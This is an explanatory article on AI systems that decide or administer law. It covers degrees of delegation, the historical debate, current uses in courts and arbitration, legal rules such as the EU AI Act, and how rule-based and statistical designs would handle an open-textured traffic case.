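# AI Systems That Judge and Administer Law: Design, Moral Understanding and Responsibility

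## What does it mean to let an AI system judge or administer law?

A regulatory AI system is an AI system that decides legal cases or applies, enforces or writes legal rules. The term covers a program that calculates what one spouse owes the other after a divorce, a camera network that fines drivers, and a still hypothetical machine that would try a murder case and pass sentence. An AI judge is a regulatory AI system that itself decides individual disputes or criminal cases, rather than advising a human who does.

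Lawyers and computer scientists have argued about machines that judge or administer law since the middle of the twentieth century, though for most of that time no machine could do the work. In *Artificially Intelligent Law*, Solum (2019) still described such laws as science fiction. But in *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) wrote that AI agents can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like a judge's.

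### Which tasks, and how much of each

Judging involves several jobs. When a driver is accused of careless driving, somebody has already written the rule against it. Somebody then has to find the facts, such as how fast the car was going and whether the road was wet. Somebody has to interpret the law by saying what "careless" covers, and somebody has to decide whether this driver was careless on that road. If so, an official enforces the decision by collecting the fine or suspending the licence.

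A legal system could give any one of these jobs to software and leave the rest to people. D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, assigned questions of law to a computer and questions of fact to a jury, because no computer then in prospect could tell whether an event had really happened. But the jobs are hard to separate. Whether a driver behaved "negligently" is partly a question of fact and partly one of law, and D'Amato's view was that a society has to choose who decides it. Applying rules also overlaps with making them, at least in common law countries such as England and the United States, where courts develop much of the law case by case. Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues (2021), in *Part II: Regulation and Policy*, point out that a court there has to interpret a rule to apply it, and in doing so may refine the rule or establish a new one. A system brought in only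 to apply the law could therefore end up making some.

For each job there is also the matter of how much control people give away. The scale runs roughly like this:

| Degree of delegation | What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Supplies information or suggests an outcome | A judge or official decides |
| Draft | Writes the decision | A judge checks, changes and signs it |
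| Appealable decision | Decides the case | A human hears any appeal |
| Final decision | Decides the case for good | Lawmakers can change the rules for later cases |
| Making of norms | Writes and revises the rules | Lawmakers set the goals |

An arrangement can move down this table without anyone planning it. Solum describes a program that helps a human trustee, a person who manages money for someone else's benefit. At first the trustee makes the investment decisions and the program does the paperwork. Then the people who set up trusts notice that the trusts do worse when the trustee overrides the program, so they instruct the trustee to follow its advice. One trustee can now look after tens of thousands of trusts, signing documents and spending almost no time on each. Eventually somebody removes the human trustee altogether, perhaps to save the fee or because human trustees sometimes steal.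 The large formal change comes at this last stage, but most of the practical change has happened by the second, when the trustee signs without much thought.

The official degree and the real one can also differ in existing systems. DissoMaster, an early program for calculating financial awards in American divorces, has no legal authority, yet Solum observes that judges and negotiating couples may treat its figure as settling the matter. A driver can contest a ticket from a speed camera, but doing so usually takes more effort than a win is worth, which makes the ticket close to final.

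People remain involved even at the far end of the scale. *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (Cuéllar and Huq, 2022) describes its own continuum, which ends with a statute that defines a bank's duty to guard against money laundering as a specific learning algorithm. The paper argues that human judgment moves into the design stage. Somebody still picks the goal, the data and the trade-offs, but does so early and out of sight. In the paper's example of an algorithm that selects families for refugee resettlement, engineers with little or no direct understanding of refugee life would almost certainly build it, before any particular family applied.

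Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished the power to make a decision from the ability to make it. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions, but only one at a time has the power to do so. The table above is about power. Ability depends on the software, and three kinds matter here. Some programs follow rules that people wrote by hand, as TAXMAN did in the 1970s for the taxation of corporate reorganisations. Statistical programs look for patterns in past cases and estimate how a new one would come out. Language models, trained on large amounts of text, read the papers of a case and write an answer in ordinary language. A society could place any of the three at almost any point on the table's scale, and could give a great deal of power to a poor system.

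### The legal ideas involved

Adjudication means deciding a particular dispute by applying law to its facts. The law comes from statutes and from precedent, meaning earlier decisions that bind or guide later courts. Courts sometimes overrule precedent, as in *Wilcox v. Wilcox*, a 1965 Wisconsin case that D'Amato discusses. A guest in a car was injured in an accident in Nebraska. Under a long line of Wisconsin precedents, the law of the place of the accident governed, and Nebraska's law would probably have barred the guest from recovering damages. But everyone involved, including the insurer, was based in Wisconsin. The state's supreme court overruled its own precedents and applied Wisconsin law as a matter of public policy. A machine that followed every earlier case would have applied Nebraska law, and whether that counts as an error depends on what one thinks precedent is for.

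A rule, such as "drive no faster than 50 km/h", fixes the outcome in advance, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves a judgment to whoever decides the case. Standards openly give the decider discretion, the freedom to choose where the law does not dictate one result. Rules give less, but legal theorists have long disagreed about how much less. In Micklitz and colleagues' account of the debate, Hans Kelsen held that a legal norm never determines a single outcome and only supplies a frame within which the official must choose. H. L. A. Hart took the more cautious view that rules settle the ordinary cases their makers had in mind, and that choice arises in cases nobody foresaw. For example, a speed limit written for cars plainly covers a delivery van, but it is less clear whether it covers an electric scooter on the pavement.

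Equity, by contrast, means departing from a general rule because applying it would be unjust in the particular case. A father who drives at 70 through a 50 zone with an unconscious child on the back seat has clearly broken the rule, and a judge who lets him off is exercising equity. Solum, who takes the idea from Aristotle, says equity is needed because life can be too complex for any set of rules, however well designed.

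Behind this vocabulary lies a quarrel over what judges do all day. Formalism holds that judges decide, or should decide, by legal sources alone. Realism holds that they also respond to morality, policy and sympathy. The realists' best-known ancestor is the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who told an audience in 1880 that the life of the law had been experience and not logic, and who later defined law as a prophecy of what the courts will in fact do. Loevinger (1949), in *Jurimetrics*, reports the argument that Holmes's successors drew from this. Every case that reaches trial has two lawyers who applied the rules and got opposite results, so the rules cannot be what decides it, and judges must be using them to justify a result afterwards. (The argument proves less than it seems to. Easy cases settle before trial, and the rules may well be what settles them.)

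If formalism is right, an AI system that applied the legal sources correctly would do everything a judge should do. If realism is right, such a system would leave out part of what judges contribute, while a system that learned from judges' past decisions would pick up both their sympathies and their prejudices.

### A traffic authority for Shanghai

In Solum's thought experiment, one machine performs nearly every task, with the highest degree of delegation. He imagines an intersection in a future Shanghai where ten major roads, three highways, six light rail lines and twenty-three pedestrian walkways meet. A motorist who arrives at the wrong moment can be stuck for five days. Human regulators have tried everything, but drivers find a way around each new rule because they don't trust one another to obey it, even though all would gain if everyone did.

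The city hands the intersection to SAITA, the Shanghai Artificially Intelligent Traffic Authority. SAITA writes the traffic code, tells drivers what is in it and enforces it with surveillance, fines and cranes that lift offending vehicles off the road. It randomly varies its rules and signs and runs controlled experiments to see which variations improve traffic flow. Soon the signs are unlike any a human official would have designed. The fine is 2,000 yuan for running an ordinary stop sign, 5,000 for a flashing one and 10,000 for one that flashes, spins and changes colour. When SAITA detects a new kind of harmful driving, it can coin a word for it, make it an offence and start a publicity campaign to explain the word. The first days go badly, but within two years traffic flows smoothly and some residents want SAITA to regulate other things.

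From this story Solum takes his definition of an "artificially intelligent law". It is a system with three capacities:

1. It generates legal norms.
2. It applies the norms it has generated.
3. It uses deep learning (machine learning with layered neural networks) to modify those norms in response to information about their effects.

DissoMaster fails the test because it only runs a formula that people gave it. An AI judge in an ordinary court might also fail, because it could have the second capacity but little of the others.

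Solum chose traffic because few people would find it alarming. The choice also makes automated law easier to accept, because nearly everyone at an intersection wants to get across and a computer can measure whether they do. SAITA's automated courts even impose jail terms for serious violations, a detail readers can overlook.

In Solum's harder cases, the systems have the same three capacities, but people no longer agree on what counts as success, so better performance can't be expected to answer every complaint. The first system regulates greenhouse gas emissions by weighing costs against benefits, and some firms and their workers lose out. The second writes the rules for prisons. It achieves the goals people gave it, including less violence, better health and better rehabilitation, but prisoners dislike some of the rules and the guards' unions fight others that cut jobs. The third uses pervasive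 surveillance to fight terrorism, and it identifies and detains people who are planning attacks as well as those carrying them out. For each function, Solum asks whether the machine would do worse than the human agency it replaces on justice, democratic control and openness. He offers this as a way of thinking about the problem and does not argue for building such systems.

### The dispute before 1980

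The early writers did not have a SAITA in mind. Loevinger, a Minneapolis lawyer, regarded jurisprudence as two thousand years of speculation without one useful answer, and wanted to replace it with "jurimetrics", the scientific investigation of legal problems. His research questions included how to measure the reliability of witnesses, which statistics would best summarise the behaviour of individual judges, and how business machines might handle public records, but none involved a machine deciding a case. Still, the project treated judging as behaviour that an outsider could record and count. Loevinger mentions an attempt in New York to keep such records, which ended after a few years because the judges found the results so disconcerting. To the complaint that science disregards human values, he replied that science is a tool and does not control its own use, just as a car does not choose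 its destination.

By 1963 the field was large enough for *Law and Contemporary Problems* to publish an issue on it, *Jurimetrics* (1963), which included Joseph Spengler's article "Machine-Made Justice". Baade's *Foreword* (1963) sorted the research so far into electronic storage and retrieval, the behavioural analysis of decisions, and symbolic logic.

The sharpest attack came from a computer scientist, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements back into questions. It alarmed him that people confided in it, and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat hundreds of patients an hour with something similar. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he extended the worry to courts. He wrote that computers can make judicial decisions, and may sometimes reach correct ones, but always "on bases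 no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). He argued that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knew how to make computers wise.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, his answer to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI research, Weizenbaum (1976) confirmed that a main point of his book was that there are things computers should not be programmed to do. He argued that a computer acquires its knowledge of the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence must stay alien to some range of human affairs. Readers easily mistake this for a claim that computers are too stupid to judge, but he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer might reach.

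D'Amato began his reply a year later by pointing out that most people who need a psychotherapist cannot afford one, so their real alternative to the computer is no help at all. He admitted that this argument does not apply neatly to courts, because litigants do not pay the judge. He therefore looked for a part of the law where human judgment is expensive and achieves little, and chose the preliminary disputes over procedure, jurisdiction and which state's law applies. He thought criminal trials were the worst place to begin, partly because a jury can acquit a defendant even when the law calls for conviction, and a computer never could.

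D'Amato's imagined machine holds all the statutes and decided cases of a jurisdiction. A lawyer types in the facts and receives a score. A positive score means the plaintiff wins, and a negative one means the defendant does. A score near zero marks a close case, and a higher court might take up cases between −0.05 and 0.05 as a matter of policy. Both sides could run the same facts before going to court, and many would decide not to go. D'Amato assumed, boldly by his own account, that the law gives one determinate answer in every case and that the computer removes human discretion entirely. He did so to isolate the question of principle.

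The drawbacks D'Amato listed included a common law that stopped developing, because new decisions would only repeat old ones, and possibly bizarre results in cases that call for empathy. The benefits included speed, low cost and impartiality. Impartiality is doubtful under his own design, because the score comes from fitting new facts to old judgments. He wrote that a computer has no bias unless somebody programs one in, but if earlier judges had favoured one class of litigant, and some fact in the records tracked that class, the machine's scores would favour it too. D'Amato saw a harmless version of this problem when he warned that the program might find a link between winning and the number of letters in a party's name.

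Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, disputed Weizenbaum's argument. Weizenbaum had not made clear whether "bases" meant the machine's internal workings or the reasons it could give for its decisions, and in Moor's view he had not shown that either was unacceptable in every case. He argued that an outsider may lack information and still be competent, as a foreign doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone born in it. Where people disagree about which decisions are correct, as they do in law, they can still test a computer by examining its justifications, which Moor thought might conceivably be outstanding one day. He believed we would have to learn from experience how good computers would become. The only permanent prohibition he wanted was on computers deciding our basic goals and values.

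This answers part of Weizenbaum's objection, but perhaps not the central part. Someone who thinks a judge must know from experience what it is like to fear prison will not be satisfied by a well-argued opinion from a machine that does not feel fear. Moor saw a different danger. He wrote that a computer may cause a decision but is not morally or legally responsible for it and cannot be sued. The responsibility stays with people, who are under strong economic pressure to stop asking whether the machine is competent and why they are using it.

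The questions these writers left open are still the main ones. How would a regulatory AI system have to be built, and what should its goals be? Could it understand morality and justice, and must a decider understand them to decide correctly? Who is responsible when a decision is wrong?

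## Where do AI systems already take part in legal decisions, and what does the law allow?

Even in the courts that have gone furthest in using AI, a person still signs the decision in every disputed case. Courts differ in how much of the work a machine has done by then, and in how much trouble it would be for the person to disagree with it. Nearly all the systems now in use either give advice or draft documents, which are the top two rows of the scale of delegation.

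### Risk scores and suggested sentences

American criminal courts have long used machine advice. In many states, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. One common tool, the Public Safety Assessment, calculates its scores from nine facts, such as the defendant's age and earlier convictions, using a published points table that a clerk could apply by hand. The judge makes the decision and can ignore the score.

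Many judges ignore risk scores. Kentucky made the scores a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, found that judges released slightly more defendants at first and then gradually returned to their old habits. Solum's trustee, by contrast, ends up signing whatever the program proposes, perhaps because the trustee has clients who compare results and complain, and nobody did that to the Kentucky judges.

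Scores also reach judges at sentencing. In 2013 a Wisconsin court sent Eric Loomis to prison for six years after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk. The company kept its formula secret, and Loomis objected that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program had reached it. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016. It held that judges could go on using COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and that each report had to carry warnings, including one that the program compares defendants with groups and cannot pick out the individual who will reoffend. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, which is easy to say and very hard to check. (Whether such scores treat racial groups fairly is a dispute of its own.)

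The courts of Sabah and Sarawak, the Malaysian states on Borneo, went further in 2020 by introducing a tool that recommends a sentence. A company owned by the Sarawak government built it from cases decided between 2014 and 2019, and the courts first tried it on drug possession and rape cases. The magistrate sees the recommendation, hears the lawyers and decides the sentence. Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, found that judges had followed the recommendation in about a third of the cases it examined. In the others, they gave lower sentences because of mitigating facts, or higher ones because they thought the recommended sentence was too weak a deterrent. Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer whose clients were among the first to face the tool, objected that Malaysia's criminal procedure code did not provide for it.

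An agreement rate of only a third suggests that the magistrates were still judging for themselves, and perhaps also that five years of cases from two states were too few to learn from.

### China's warnings to judges

In China, software advises judges as part of their ordinary work. Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo, in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, trace this to a campaign for consistent judgments. Courts had tried asking superiors to review decisions, but this was impractical and undermined the judge who had heard the case. Software now sends judges similar cases before they decide, and issues an "abnormal judgment warning" if the proposed outcome differs greatly from past data.

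The warning is formally advice, like a Kentucky bail score. But judges receive a bail score in everyaffected case whatever they think, and they receive the warning only when they are about to do something unusual. The Wisconsin judges who overruled their own precedents in *Wilcox* would have triggered it, as would a judge exercising equity. Its effect depends largely on who else sees it and whether judges have to explain unusual rulings to anyone. Without figures for how often judges change their rulings after a warning, an outsider cannot tell whether the system catches careless mistakes or discourages unusual rulings that were justified.

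By 2017, well before today's language models, a court in the Wujiang district of Suzhou was testing software that drafted decisions in simple criminal cases. According to Chesterman and colleagues, one click produced proposed grounds of decision, including the sentence to impose. Other courts followed. In 2024, Shenzhen's intermediate court introduced a language model to help with work at every stage from filing a case to drafting the judgment.

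The most famous depiction of Chinese court AI is a video from Hangzhou's Internet Court. It shows a pre-trial meeting in which an animated judge in black robes asks a defendant whether he objects to the plaintiff's evidence. The question is procedural, and Chesterman and colleagues describe the video as partly propaganda.

### Estonia's robot judge

Estonia has no robot judges, although people often name it as the country that already has them. The story comes from a March 2019 article in *Wired*, which other outlets repeated. The World Economic Forum's version, *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019), said that the justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design a machine that would decide small claims, with a human judge able to revise the result. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called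 the *Wired* article misleading and wrote that the public sector had never had such a project "or even an ambition".

The ministry did plan to automate payment orders. A creditor applies for an order requiring a debtor to pay, and if the debtor objects, the claim leaves this procedure and can go to an ordinary court. The department that handles these orders processes about half of Estonia's civil cases. When the ministry wrote, court officials ran the procedure with software that generated and sent the documents, which nobody had to sign. By March 2026, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia AI Justice Atlas* (2026) described a semi-automated procedure for claims of up to €8,000, in which a computer automatically issues orders based on information from the parties.

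This may delegate more to a machine than anything in China's courts does. But the decision requires almost no judgment, because the machine issues the order when nobody has disputed the debt.

### An AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties take their dispute to a private decision-maker and agree in advance to accept the result. The American Arbitration Association, which has run such cases since 1926, opened an "AI arbitrator" to the public in November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, and that no major arbitral institution had previously used AI to generate awards.

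The tool handles two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, so it never has to assess whether a witness is lying. Both sides must opt in. After they file their papers, the system summarises each side's arguments, and the parties correct any misunderstandings. The system then applies the association's rulebook and the pattern of past awards to propose an outcome. This counts as a draft on the scale of delegation because a human arbitrator reviews the outcome, revises it if necessary and authorises the award, as AAA-ICDR (2025) explained at the launch.

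Letting the parties check the summary improves on ordinary practice because they can object to a misunderstanding before the case is decided. In court, a party who suspects that the judge hasn't understood their argument has to wait for the judgment to find out. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) suggests that the process may be more transparent than the association's usual process.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported that the tool had not issued a single award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. A party with a weak case has little reason to agree to a faster and more predictable decision, which may keep the number of cases low for some time. The association claims time savings that start at 20 to 25 per cent and cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent compared with its ordinary documents-only cases. With no awards by March, those figures are presumably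 estimates.

### Judges and their staff

The AI tools that judges and their clerks choose to use themselves may now matter more than the systems courts have formally adopted. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of those who replied, more than 60 per cent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. They preferred tools inside legal databases such as Westlaw to general chatbots.

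| What judges said they use AI for | Share |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last row represents two judges, and it is unclear what they meant by it. The whole table calls for some caution, because judges with strong views about AI may have been more or less likely to respond than others. Some answers were also inconsistent. Fifteen judges said they did not use AI in their work, although a few questions earlier they had reported using one of the listed tools.

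Almost 40 per cent of the judges said that their staff used AI for legal research, and a few did not know whether their staff did. About a fifth forbid their staff to use it, and about a quarter have no official policy. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The tool's memo cited eleven cases, ten of which did not exist.

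State courts were slower to start using AI. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reports on a survey of 443 judges and court staff in the spring of 2025, in which 17 per cent said their court was using generative AI and 68 per cent reported staff shortages. *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment*, from the National Center for State Courts, summarises the following year's survey, in which judges and staff reported using AI mainly for drafting, editing and research. They expected it to save them nine hours a week within five years, but worried most that people would rely on it so much that their own skills would decline.

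In the summer of 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings containing invented material that had already entered the public record. Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, and his order quoted passages that the cited cases did not contain. Wingate said his clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a drafting assistant, and his opinion referred to parties and allegations unrelated to the case (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*, 2025). Both judges had signed the rulings, as The Washington Times (2025) noted. Litigants pointed out the mistakes, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

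The survey would probably have counted the New Jersey episode as "legal research", its most common and seemingly most harmless category. But a judge who relies on an invented precedent may reach the wrong result even without delegating any decision to a machine. The judge's signature was supposed to prevent this, and most of the rules on AI in court also depend on that signature.

### European law

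The EU's AI Act classes AI systems for courts as high-risk but does not ban them. Annex III of the Act (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024) lists systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a concrete set of facts, as well as systems used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it.

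None of these duties binds a court system yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law published on 24 July. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The Act addresses AI judges most clearly in Recital 61, which allows AI to support judges but not to replace them, because "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law and guides courts in reading it, but does not create a duty by itself. The Act's list of prohibited practices does not include using a machine to decide lawsuits. For a government that wanted to do so, its own constitution would more likely be the obstacle. Germany's constitution, for example, entrusts judicial power to the judges.

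Drafting tools can count as high-risk. In draft guidance from July 2026, the European Commission gives this classification to a system that groups similar claims, finds earlier decisions and proposes text for the new one, because its outputs taken together may influence the result. The Wujiang software would surely count too. Software that detects departures from earlier decisions is exempt only if it checks an assessment that a human has already completed, according to the wording quoted in a consultation response by the CCBE (2025), which represents Europe's bar associations. A Chinese-style warning would probably not qualify, because it comes while the judge can still change the decision.

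Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. One of the exceptions allows EU or national law to authorise such decisions if it also protects the person's rights and interests. Estonia's payment orders offer a possible model for such protection, since the debtor can stop the automatic procedure by objecting. A separate directive sets a similar rule for criminal courts.

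The EU's Court of Justice made it harder to get around the word "solely" by, for example, having a clerk approve whatever a machine produces. Its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, about a German credit agency, held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a sentencing recommendation might count as a decision if judges almost always followed it, but would not if they followed it a third of the time. The case was about loans, however, and it is uncertain how far the ruling applies to courts.

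### Court rules elsewhere

Outside the EU, the most direct rules have come from the bodies that run the courts.

| Where | Text | Who decides | What AI may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Supreme People's Court opinion, December 2022 | A judge, however advanced the technology becomes | Supply results for reference |
| Brazil | National Council of Justice, Resolution 615, March 2025 | A judge, who remains fully responsible | Draft text under the judge's direction and review |
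| Kerala, India | High Court policy for the district courts, July 2025 | A judge; no AI for findings, orders or judgments | Limited tasks with approved tools, under human supervision |
| England and Wales | Guidance for judicial office holders, October 2025 | Judges are personally responsible for what they issue | Summaries and administrative work; the guidance advises against relying on it for legal research |
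| US federal courts | Interim guidance, July 2025 | Judges, whom the guidance warns against delegating decisions | Whatever local policy permits |

China, Brazil and Kerala explicitly reserve the decision for a human. The English and American texts are guidance, written on the assumption that a judge decides. This guidance warns against delegating the decision to AI and leaves much of the rest to the judge's good sense.

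The Chinese opinion is stricter than China's reputation suggests. It also gives users the right to refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time. That right is hard to reconcile with a system meant to warn judges even if they have not asked for its help.

Unlike Wisconsin, Brazil has a resolution that bars courts from basing decisions on tools that assess people's personality or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending. This seems to rule out using a COMPAS report at sentencing. The resolution is less strict about drafting. Judges who use a language model to help write a ruling can choose whether to mention it in the text, so the losing party may never know.

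Kerala's policy binds only that state's district courts. In a speech in September 2026, N. V. Anjaria, a judge of India's Supreme Court, took the same position for the whole justice system, saying that AI "cannot be the decision-maker" (IANS, *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker*, 2026). The speech did not create a binding rule, and at the same event the chief justice of the Gujarat High Court said that clear rules were needed to separate the tasks AI may do from those that belong to human judgment.

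Smith's *No judicial drones* describes interviews with twelve British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. They saw potential for AI to resolve some small claims completely, and one contrasted a £500 dispute over a second-hand car with sending somebody to prison or taking a child into care. In a 2025 tax case, *Evans v HMRC*, the tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the documents, had checked the summaries, and had not used it for legal research. Parliament loosened the rules on automated decisions outside the courts with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act replaced Britain's version of GDPR Article 22 with a general permission for such decisions, subject to safeguards such as human review on request, and kept the stricter rule mainly for sensitive data such as health records.

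All these rules are hard to apply to a judge or arbitrator who signs a decision without making it. In one case, an arbitrator dismissed a Quebec care provider's claim against the public health authority for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars because it came after a 90-day deadline. An AI system had invented the case law and scholarship central to the award. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award, finding that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*).

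The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the award could have survived if the arbitrator had verified the authorities, or if the false ones had been marginal. Later courts can apply this test, but it concerns the arbitrator's checking and does little to establish who did the reasoning. If the program had cited real cases, the parties would probably never have found out how much of the award it wrote.

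## How would an AI judge work, step by step?

Suppose a statute fines anyone who drives faster than 50 km/h, unless the driver had a "reasonable excuse". A camera records a car at 62. The driver says that her son had cut his arm badly, that she was taking him to hospital, and that she didn't think an ambulance would come in time. Does she have to pay?

Hand-written rules, statistical prediction and a language model would each handle the case differently, but the phrase "reasonable excuse" is the hard part in all three designs. Lawyers call such phrases open-textured, meaning that nobody can list in advance everything they cover.

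### Rules written by hand

As a logical rule, the statute might look like this:

```
X must pay the fine
    if X drove at speed S
    and S is greater than 50
    and not [X had a reasonable excuse]
```

The program works backwards from the conclusion that the driver must pay, checking each condition in turn. The speed condition is met because the camera recorded 62, which is greater than 50. The program then searches for a rule that defines a reasonable excuse. It finds none, so it prompts the person using it to decide whether the driver had one, which is the only point in dispute.

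The layout imitates a well-known early program. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages into such rules over two months in 1983, without expert legal help. The act suited the method because citizenship depends mainly on concrete facts such as when and where a person was born. But it also contains vague phrases, including "having reasonable excuse". The program treated vague conditions as met and gave a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The same approach would give our driver only the answer she already knew, that she must pay unless she had a reasonable excuse.

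The programmers could try to define the phrase. Sergot and colleagues considered adding rules of thumb drawn from earlier cases, but left them out of their program and warned that such rules might not cover every case. For example, a rule that excuses anyone taking an injured person to hospital would excuse a father whose daughter has grazed her knee, but not a woman escaping a forest fire.

Even the word "not" involves a legal choice, because in this kind of programming it means that the program has failed to prove something. If nobody enters an excuse, the driver pays, so the code puts the burden of proof on her whether or not the statute does. The nationality act caused a similar problem. It treats an abandoned newborn as a citizen unless somebody shows that the child does not qualify. The most obvious translation into code would have refused citizenship to a baby whose parents nobody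 could identify, which is the opposite of the act's purpose.

A speed limit is harder to code than it looks. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to issue tickets based on speed data from a single hour-long commute. The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Among other things, the programmers had to decide whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one offence or many. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all said no except one, who would accept if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

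Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, watched fifteen small teams turn part of the American bankruptcy code into an advice program. Six teams included an upper-level law student. Only two of the fifteen programs correctly handled a fairly clear part of the text, which dealt with three kinds of debt separately. Another, open-textured part lets people escape student loans that would cause them "undue hardship". Most teams without a law student simply asked users whether they faced undue hardship. Five of the six teams with a law student replaced the courts' tests with stricter and more precise ones. Many of the law students, for example, replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although judges have cancelled the loans of people who live above it.

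These were students working on a short task, and a government department would presumably test its code more thoroughly. But its programmers would still tend to make the rules stricter, because a precise condition is easier to program than a vague one. In the speeding case, they might replace "reasonable excuse" with "a hospital admission within thirty minutes".

Several governments now write some of their law as code, a practice called "rules as code". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists New Zealand's Better Rules programme, which began in 2018, and the use of the programming language Catala for parts of French tax law. Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since 2018, and New South Wales translated a regulation on community gaming into code in 2020.

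The method has advantages for the people it affects. The same inputs always produce the same result, although two clerks may enter different answers to the question about the excuse. The explanations are also accurate because they show the actual derivation. Users of the nationality program could type "why" to learn why it needed a fact, or "how" to see the rules behind a conclusion. Eloquence doesn't change how the program applies the rules. A driver can still lie about the facts, and if the code is public, she can work out which lie would help her.

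An appeal also has clear targets, because the driver can argue that an input was false or that a line of code misstates the statute. Correcting that line fixes the problem for everyone. This should improve contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. But Escher and colleagues report that automated legal systems rarely include a route for appeal, and that people have died while waiting to get back health care that a system had wrongly cut off.

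### Prediction from past cases

A statistical program does not need a definition of "reasonable excuse". It needs a large number of earlier cases in which judges accepted or rejected one. Somebody first turns each case into a row of features, such as how far the driver exceeded the limit, whether there was a medical emergency and whether a hospital record supports the story. The software then finds the weights that best fit the judges' decisions. With invented numbers, the result might be:

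```
score = −2.0
        − 0.05 × (km/h over the limit)
        + 2.5 × (medical emergency: 1 or 0)
        + 1.2 × (hospital record: 1 or 0)

probability of being excused = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))
```

Our driver was 12 km/h over the limit, had a medical emergency and can produce a hospital record. Her score is −2.0 − 0.6 + 2.5 + 1.2 = 1.1, which gives a probability of about 75 per cent. If the court excuses everyone above 50 per cent, she pays nothing. D'Amato's imagined machine worked in much the same way.

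The woman escaping a forest fire drove at the same speed, but no earlier driver had her excuse, so the table has no column for it. The program records no medical emergency and no hospital record, and calculates a 7 per cent chance, the same as for somebody late for work. The court cannot tell from that figure that the case is new. A careful designer could add a test that sends unusual cases to a person, but the test can only detect what somebody has recorded, and this driver's recorded details look ordinary.

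The method also needs a lot of data. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon describes each case as a point in space, with one axis for each relevant aspect. The program has to draw a line between the cases each side won. His example is the American law on searching cars without a warrant, where the axes are privacy and urgency. With more aspects, finding the line can take hundreds or thousands of cases, which traffic courts have but many areas of law do not.

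Drivers with the same recorded features get the same result, which is consistent but not always fair, since they may differ in ways nobody recorded. Because the formula is simple, the court can truthfully tell the driver that the emergency added 2.5 to her score. But this only describes how judges have tended to treat drivers like her, and doesn't justify treating them that way. If the court attached a written opinion about the duties of parents, that opinion would have had no effect on the result.

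Parties could manipulate the program by producing the features that score points. Once lawyers learn that a hospital record is worth 1.2 points, drivers will go to the emergency department just to get one.

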